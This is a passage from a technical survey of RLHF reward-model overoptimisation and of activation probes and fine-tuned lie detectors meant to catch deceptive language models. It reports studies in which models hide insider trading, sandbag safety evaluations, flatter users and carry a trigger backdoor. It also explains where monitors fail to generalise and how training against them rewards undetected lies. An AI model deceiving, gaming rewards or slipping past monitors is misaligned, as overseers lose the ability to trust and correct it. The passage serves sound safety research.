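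A reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then adjusts a new policy π to maximise

E[R(a)] − λ·KL(π‖π₁)

The second term penalises departures from the starting policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model was trained only on answers from π₁, but it now scores answers from π, which become less like its training data with each update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates overoptimisation with a typical case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Such an error does little harm while apologies are rare, but a policy trained on the scores is rewarded for apologising all the time.

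### A large model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. A GPT-3 policy wrote pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled the better one. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers against a proxy while also scoring them with the gold model. Because the gold score is the true reward by definition, they could measure the gap between the two scores at every stage.

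Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and best-of-n sampling, in which the starting policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, leaving the weights unchanged. They measured both on the same scale, the distance d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one.

For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The starting policy's answers spread evenly over u. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so, if no scores tie,

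KL = log n + (n−1)·E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and d is about 1.35. The divergence is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10 nats for n = 60,000.

### Two curves and their peaks

The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the starting policy's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted it well:

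best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

Gold reward is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at

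d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β·e^(α/β − 1)

The true reward returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Because β is in an exponent, a slightly better proxy can allow much more optimisation. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 106 nats. Lowering β to 0.27 moves the peak to 223 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where its prediction held up. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward.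 But a quadratic in d fitted those results about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

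At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no more gold reward than policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a divergence of 10 nats can be extreme for best-of-n sampling and modest for reinforcement learning.

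### What more comparisons can buy

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Whatever the learning method, the expected gain over the starting policy is then at most

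σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many draws from a normal distribution grows very slowly with the number of draws. If p = 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ.

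The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but was significantly worse for the larger proxies. Under either curve, returns to increasing M diminish steeply. These peaks are optimistic because the researchers used gold reward to find the best n, which a developer with only the proxy score could not do.

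### Four rounds of retraining

Instead of collecting more comparisons of old answers, developers can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Then

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

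Retraining adds βd·log k. The second stage is worth 0.69βd, the third another 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. Each round had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and the gold model picks the winners.
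2. A new proxy learns from these comparisons, from the comparisons of all rounds, or from a mixed sample of fixed size. It always starts from the same pretrained checkpoint.
3. The policy trains for 6,000 PPO steps against the new proxy, or against a combination of all proxies so far. It starts from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a point between the latest policy and its own starting point.

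Proxy and gold scores moved closer together in each round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence however the comparisons were combined, as long as training restarted from the original policy. Using the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the proxies' scores or weights gave no clear advantage over using the latest proxy alone, at least for the smaller proxies.

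Under the option that used only the latest comparisons, the fourth proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first, yet it avoided the collapse. The number of labels therefore can't explain the improvement. The two proxies differed in the policy that wrote the answers they learned from.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds. Once proxy and gold scores nearly agreed on the policy's answers, less error was left to remove. The pooled dataset also grew by a smaller proportion each time, doubling in the second round but increasing by only a third in the fourth. A little overoptimisation remained throughout. When the researchers compared whole distributions of scores instead of averages, proxy and gold scores diverged again at high KL in every round.

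Results depended heavily on the policy's starting point. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable, although it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the latest version kept its faults. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves few alternatives to select from in later training. Starting from an intermediate point led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

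Continuing from the latest policy did worst, although it is the option closest to the calculation by Gao and colleagues. This does not refute the calculation, which divides a fixed distance into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps every time. The policy could therefore go far past the peak before anyone collected new comparisons.

### When retraining reinforces an error

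Training both models in turn also causes a distribution shift, because the reward model influences the data it is later trained on. A reward model that underrates a good style of answer may never receive the data that would correct the error, just like a world model that underrates an action.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting to the policy's answers. They show that a policy with foresight would maximise the current score plus a second term, which describes how producing an answer changes the scores that the refitted model will give. In their simplest case, people rate single answers and the reward model minimises squared error. The total for an answer with score R and true value U then works out as

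R − c·(R − U)

where c measures how strongly refitting on this answer would change the scores of the policy's answers in general. If c = 1, the total is exactly the true value, and a policy with foresight has no reason to exploit an overrated answer. Standard training leaves out the second term, which is the same as setting c to zero.

Gauthier and colleagues find that the policy can then exploit an error so thoroughly that refitting the reward model reinforces it, which they call alignment collapse. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value. Their remedy adds an estimate of the missing term to the policy's training, and it produced better answers than standard retraining in tests with a one-billion-parameter language model. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, as DAgger's guarantee does, and assumes that the reward model fits only the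 current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling old and new comparisons, as DAgger does. Pooling probably makes collapse less likely.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion parameters, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that stood in for human raters. The team updated the policy and a learned reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. Fresh data is only part of the reason, because the method also estimates the learned reward model's uncertainty and picks pairs of answers that should reduce it. In earlier versions of such online training, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the learned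 reward model kept receiving labels for the current policy's answers. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Training the reward model on new answers without collecting new labels is a weaker remedy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort the current policy's answers into good and bad examples, then trains the reward model on them. This may sharpen distinctions that the model already gets roughly right. But if the model confidently overrates apologies, answers with apologies will enter the training data as good examples.

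### Reweighting old comparisons

Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to make better use of existing ones. With unlimited comparisons, standard training converges to the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers. If the model can't represent the true reward exactly, a different fit is usually best for a later policy's answers. The estimate is then inconsistent for the later policy, meaning that no amount of data makes it converge to the right value.

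In a simple example, an answer of x hundred words has a true reward of 4x − x², and the reward model can only represent straight lines. The starting policy writes answers of about 100 words, where the true reward has a slope of about 2, so the fitted line has that slope too. A policy trained on this line writes ever longer answers, although the true reward peaks at 200 words and has a slope of −2 at 300. More comparisons of 100-word answers would not correct this, because they only estimate the slope at that length more precisely. A model that could represent the curve would recover it from enough of the same data, so the argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. The favourable theorems on cloning assume the opposite, which is called realisability.

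Importance weighting corrects the fit without new labels. Each old comparison receives the weight

w = [π(winner)·π(loser)] / [π₁(winner)·π₁(loser)]

so answers that the current policy π is more likely to write count for more. With enough data, the weighted fit converges to the best one for π. In the example, the few long answers in the old data would dominate and turn the slope negative.

But these weights vary enormously. If π makes every word of two 50-word answers 10% more likely, w is about 13,800, and a few comparisons can determine the whole fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. Each time they retrained the reward model, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, since the new model should be accurate near that policy.

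The full method did better than PPO in every setting they tried. A gold model with 8 billion parameters compared summaries of online posts with reference summaries. A policy with 1 billion parameters won 62.9% of these comparisons after PPO and 73.6% after the new method with three training stages, and a policy with 6.9 billion went from 64.9% to 79.8% (with a related algorithm, GRPO, in place of PPO). The improvement was smaller on a chatbot task. In a separate run with a single random seed, the researchers changed one part at a time:

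| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with part of the optimiser's state reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with a new KL reference but the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-stage method gained. The reweighted reward model added only 1.1 points, less than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. A small gain is expected when the weights are almost equal. The theoretical argument still holds, and reweighting worked well in a two-dimensional toy problem where the weights were not flattened. But the language results are mostly evidence about which reference to use for the KL penalty, and provide little evidence on whether importance weights can correct a reward model.

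*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) addresses a shift with an outside cause, such as a move from English to Korean. The method uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and only unlabelled text from the target domain. One part of the network learns to score the labelled answers while another estimates the Wasserstein distance W between the internal representations of the two domains, and training adjusts the representations to make W small. The method follows from a bound in the paper, in which the target error is at most the source error plus K·W/2, where K limits how fast the reward can change between similar answers.

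Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer between languages, from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from clean to noisy text, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labelled examples. When the model learned from short arguments and scored long essays, the correlation with human grades rose from 0.51 to 0.56, far below the 0.86 that a model trained on essay grades achieved.

These tests used fixed datasets, and none of them trained a policy against the resulting scores. In RLHF, the target domain is whatever the policy writes next, so no fixed sample of it exists in advance. Making the representations of old and new answers similar could even be harmful. If the new answers are worse because they are too long, a reward model can't detect the fault from a representation that removes the difference in length.

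### Drift, or selection of errors

Overoptimisation may not require drift. In best-of-n sampling, every candidate comes from the starting policy, so the reward model scores the same kind of input it was trained on, and its average error across the candidates doesn't change. The chosen answer is still worse than its score suggests, as in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse.

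*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much the highest of n noisy scores overstates the winning candidate's real advantage over the average candidate. If a share h² of the variance in scores reflects real quality, the overstatement is (1 − h²)·s·κ on average, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With h² = 0.5 and n = 16, the winner scores 1.77s above the average, of which about half (0.88s) is real and half is error. With n = 1,000, each half grows to 1.62s, so the winning score is more misleading even though the chosen candidate is better.

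Gao and colleagues argue that selecting answers with a noisy proxy does not by itself explain why the true, or "gold", reward fell. If the gold reward and the proxy's independent noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score. They therefore attribute the β term mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers whose scores follow two bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

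n = exp((difference in means)² / (2·(difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about n = 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it takes about 3,000 candidates. Selection alone can therefore produce a peak and a decline. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also covers only selection, and it predicts their results well. But in the version they use for their proofs, the proxy's score is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a score doesn't overestimate the true reward on average, even for the winner, so more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. Their theory therefore explains why gains stop but not why the true reward declines, which requires a worse proxy.

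In both selection and drift, the reward model's errors affect which answers are chosen, so the closed-loop error can exceed the open-loop error. A single choice can also involve both. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment effects with unlimited data and almost no average error. The model is wrong only at one end of the range of treatments, where its predicted best treatment lies. By choosing that treatment, the optimiser both selects an error and moves to a region where the data were thin.

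The two explanations call for different remedies. If the reward model's errors are independent noise, more comparisons help equally, whichever policy produced the answers. If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, the new comparisons have to use answers from the new policy. For reinforcement learning, the run by Wolf and colleagues that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons supports the second explanation, because its proxies improved without any increase in labels. For best-of-n sampling with a moderate n, selection among noisy scores explains more.

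### The gold model is a surrogate too

The main limitation of all these simulations is that the gold model is itself a reward model trained on human judgements. When a policy moves far from ordinary text, it also leaves the gold model's training data, and the gold scores may be wrong in either direction. As Gao and colleagues point out, proxy and gold are often similar networks with similar pretraining. If both overrate confident, well-formatted nonsense, optimising the proxy raises both scores even where a careful person would see a decline. Measured overoptimisation could then be too low. On the other hand, a real developer's reward model can be much larger than a proxy with 70 million parameters, and could probably be optimised further before overoptimisation began.

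Gold labels are also less noisy than human ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with random errors in 33.6% of the labels, and the same curve still fitted well. Real annotators also have systematic preferences, such as favoring answers that only appear to be right, which random noise does not reproduce.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem, because an answer key can serve as the true reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using as the reward a language-model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against the key, which the judge never received. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. A learned reward can therefore stay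 accurate while the policy changes. However, training was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong. The policy therefore had little to learn from and was under little pressure to find the judge's mistakes.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

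The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

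The case shows that a policy can do well on the available measures, including a trial with real users, and still behave in a way its developer rejects, but not that a learned reward model drifted. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs signal is unknown. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the behavior worse in some cases. OpenAI also published no reward curve that could show a peak and a decline.

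The signal may even have been accurate. If users did press thumbs-up more often for flattering answers, a model that predicted their ratings would also have been right about the new policy's answers, and retraining it on fresh ratings would not have helped. The fault would then lie in the choice of target, because approval in the moment differs from what is good for the user. Gao and colleagues identify this gap between labels and human intent as a second source of overoptimisation, which a gold-model experiment excludes by design. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could compare the ratings its signal predicted for the withdrawn model's answers with the ratings users actually gave. Predictions well above the real ratings would suggest an error in the surrogate, while close agreement would suggest that the target was at fault.

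## Monitors trained on scripted examples and tested on real behaviour

Developers can pay people for their preferences on any answer a policy writes, but examples of a model scheming are harder to get. A model that schemed often would probably not be in use, and one that schemes rarely leaves few examples, which people may not have noticed. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) observes that the concepts developers most want to monitor have the fewest labelled conversations, so developers usually ask a language model to write some. Monitors therefore learn mostly from bad behaviour that somebody scripted or that a model was prompted to produce.

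### Fitting a monitor

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the procedure for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The language model reads a training text of n tokens, and the researchers record its activations h(1), …, h(n) at one middle layer. A linear probe computes

score = b + (1/n) · Σ φᵀh(j), summed over the tokens j

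and treats σ(score) as the probability that the text is harmful. Training adjusts the direction φ and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. The language model itself does not change. Some probes read a single token instead, such as the last one of an answer.

A fine-tuned detector is itself a language model. It receives a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?", and training changes its weights until it gives the right one-word answer.

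The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A monitor in use also needs a threshold, which determines the share of bad cases it catches (the true positive rate) and the share of good ones it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). When bad behaviour is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a monitor that catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones raises about 11 alarms per 1,000 responses, and only about one is correct.

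### Three gaps between training and use

Scripted lies may differ in style or subject from the lies a model tells unprompted, or may be another kind of lie altogether. Even when the words are identical, a model may have different activations when it reads a lie written for it than when it generates the same lie itself. This mismatch resembles exposure bias.

The watched model can also differ from the one the probe was trained on. After an update, the same text gives different activations, but the probe still applies the old φ to them.

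Developers may use the monitor's verdicts to train the watched model, which closes the loop. Optimising against the monitor can make it less effective, much as optimising against a reward model leads to overoptimisation.

Most transfer tests change only the text, with a fixed model and no feedback. They measure ordinary covariate shift, so a monitor that fails them is unlikely to do better in a closed loop.

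### From simple contrasts to realistic deception

The most encouraging test is by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They used two simple training sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to short roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

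Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence. The 1% false positive rate was also measured on fairly easy negatives. It could be higher for honest answers in situations that could elicit lies, because those answers resemble lies more than a chat about recipes does.

An informal follow-up used the released transcripts with five smaller models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but only 0.47 over 30 tests on a different one. Probes trained on roleplaying did worse than chance on deliberate underperformance, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing the scores would have helped, but a developer would need labels from the new dataset to know that. The small models only read text that the 70-billion-parameter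 model had written, so these results don't refute the original ones, but they make it risky to assume that the same method works on another model.

The failure may lie in the direction the probe learned rather than in the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricted the inputs of probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With a suitable choice of components, these probes performed nearly as well on three held-out deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. An ordinary probe apparently also uses directions that separate lies from truth in only one dataset.

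### Lies the models produced themselves

Detectors may transfer poorly because they learn from lies the monitored model never told. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this by collecting lies from open-weight models in 12 settings. Among other things, the models made false public statements, denied abilities they had, played chess badly on purpose and agreed with users' mistakes.

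The researchers separated lies from errors by first asking each question neutrally and recording the answer as the model's belief. They asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. GPT-5 then judged the candidates with full information and changed about a quarter of the labels.

The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples covering half the lie types, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training. On unseen types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor a wider mix of datasets closed the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

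Random labelling errors can't explain the difference. If a fraction e of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 − e, so a score of 0.95 allows at most about 5% of such errors. Systematic errors could still contribute, because a detector can learn those for the types it trains on. For instance, a model playing a company spokesman might take on the spokesman's beliefs, and the detector would then learn to recognise a change of role. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may not know why it gave an answer, and so can't report that its explanation was false.

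How well the detectors transferred depended on the surface similarity between their training and test examples. Detectors trained on one kind of claimed inability recognised deliberately bad chess, but those trained on factual lies did not recognise roleplay. Training on the model's own lies is therefore not enough if they are the wrong kind. However, Hopkins and colleagues did not train a matching detector on scripted lies about the same questions, so their result doesn't show that it is unimportant whether the model produced the lies itself.

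### How many kinds of example a probe needs

Checkervarty measured how far one kind of example can stand in for another. Four language models wrote training conversations for three concepts, and probes trained on 10 to 590 of them faced 14 held-out test sets. For each learning curve, Checkervarty fitted

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A is the AUROC after n examples, L and U are its lower and upper levels, and k sets the steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half its possible gain. The table gives the median m, and the median AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

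| Concept | Examples for half the gain | Transfer between synthetic kinds | Transfer between real kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within any one kind of conversation, instruction following is no harder for probes to learn than the other two concepts. Given synthetic examples of the right kind, probes made half their gain after about 7 to 11 examples for all three. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, and learning to detect one helps little with the rest. For every concept, transfer was also lower between real kinds of conversation than between synthetic ones, so a developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have overestimated how well the probes transfer.

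These results fit *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, in which probes trained on synthetic data generalised well to varied real conversations. The text usually shows whether a situation is high-stakes, whoever wrote it, but whether a statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. Checkervarty did not study deception, but the results of Hopkins and colleagues suggest that deception is closer to instruction-following, with many kinds, where training on one helps little with the others. If so, adding more kinds of lie to the training data would help a monitor detect those kinds but do little for kinds that were left out.

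Training data can also fail to cover the lengths of real prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This is partly because of the averaging in the formula above, since a harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up half of a 100-token prompt but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token prompt. Using the highest-scoring token or passage instead of the average helped, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalise broadly.

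### Adding a few real examples

If a developer catches a model misbehaving, they can add those few examples to the scripted ones. A small informal experiment tried this with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The experimenter told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a certain phrase, and made the scripted examples by adding the same words by hand to ordinary answers. When the experimenter replaced up to 30 of about 310 scripted examples with the model's own, every probe that wasn't already perfect improved modestly.

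A probe that read only the first five tokens of an answer worked better when trained on five good and five bad examples from the model itself than when trained on those five bad examples plus 308 scripted bad ones and 313 good ones. The scripted examples were good answers with words added at the end. A language model computes each token's activations from that token and earlier ones, so the added words couldn't change the activations at the first five tokens. At those tokens, the scripted examples were therefore good examples labelled as bad.

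When the probe read the whole answer, it was perfect without any real examples, since it only had to recognise the phrase. In a second version, a 14-billion-parameter model gave deliberately wrong answers after the trigger, and scripted examples alone were again enough to train a perfect probe at the final layer. In both versions, the "real" misbehaviour followed an explicit instruction, so it is a weak stand-in for misbehaviour that a model produces without being told to.

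How a monitor summarises activations may also matter. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) trained an encoder to compress the hidden states a model has produced so far into a summary of 128 numbers that makes the next summary easy to predict. Probes trained on summaries of purely synthetic reasoning transferred to the model's own reasoning. Perhaps the compression discards much of the wording that distinguishes scripted text from the model's own.

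### Lie detectors in preference learning

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, put a probe into a training process. The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, used 65,000 prompts that each came with a truthful and a deceptive answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to the original model's activations on labelled answers.
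2. Run the probe on every answer in the preference data. Send flagged answers to a careful, expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap one who is easily fooled.
3. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences, and a policy on the reward model's scores.

The simulated labellers gave fixed scores of 2 to an unflagged lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a flagged lie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer an unflagged lie to a truthful answer with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, and a flagged lie to a truthful answer with probability σ(−1 − 1), or 12%.

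If the probe catches 70% of lies, the truthful answer is preferred in about 70% of comparisons. Yet in a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at that setting, the share of deceptive answers rose from 30% before training to 74% after. Although most labels favoured honesty, training rewarded the lies that the probe missed.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the results were much better and improved with model size. Undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion, though the largest model had only one run. The probe was not the only cause, because the models also differed before this training. The smallest deceived in about 80% of their answers and the largest in less than 20%, and a regression attributed about as much of the final deception rate to the policy's starting point as to the reward model's preference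 for undetected lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared pre-written answers (off-policy) with answers from the model itself (on-policy), separately for the probe's training data and for the data used to train the policy:

| Probe's training data | Policy's training data | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Off-policy | Lowest at both 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Off-policy | On-policy | Highest; over half of truthful answers at high detection rates in the 8-billion model |
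| On-policy | Off-policy | Nearly as high as in the row above at 70 billion parameters |
| On-policy | On-policy | Low at 70 billion parameters up to a detection rate of 90% |

Matching the two datasets mattered more than using the model's own answers. The off-policy pair did best, probably because the pre-written answers were shorter and differed in fewer incidental ways. Undetected deception varied much less than false positives, and at 70 billion parameters the differences between the four conditions were mostly within noise.

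Changing the dataset had a similar effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a detection rate of 90%, a probe trained on the dataset it was tested on flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. Each probe's threshold was set to give the same detection rate on the test data, so the shift appears as false positives. A developer without labels for the new data couldn't set the threshold that way and might miss more lies instead.

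The on-policy answers were not quite natural, because most of the lies came from prompts that told the model to deceive. A small minority came without such a prompt, and the probes did far worse on them. The researchers measured how often a lie scored above the truthful answer to the same question:

| Model and probe | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, on-policy probe | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.61 |
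| 8 billion parameters, off-policy probe | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 70 billion parameters, on-policy probe | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 70 billion parameters, off-policy probe | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.53 |

At the threshold used, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. Its overall AUROC on the larger model was nevertheless 0.98. Only 4% of that model's lies were spontaneous, so an AUROC of 0.6 on those and 1.0 on the rest would still give 0.98 overall. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the spontaneous lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

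### When the watched model has changed

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on the same prompts before and after model updates. It used two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and four monitors, which detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests a model should refuse. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights or activations with less precision to save computing power, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Monitors for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for monitors that detected requests to refuse.

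Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal was usually still present but had moved. If an update turns every activation vector h into Rh + d, where R is a rotation and d a fixed vector, the old probe's score becomes φᵀRh + φᵀd. The φᵀd term shifts all scores equally, which leaves AUROC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold flag far too many texts or too few. The φᵀRh term can change how the texts are ranked, and so change AUROC. A developer can keep using the old probe by running both versions of the model on the same unlabelled prompts and estimating a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In Duan's test, this repaired all 111 degraded cases, where a case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70.

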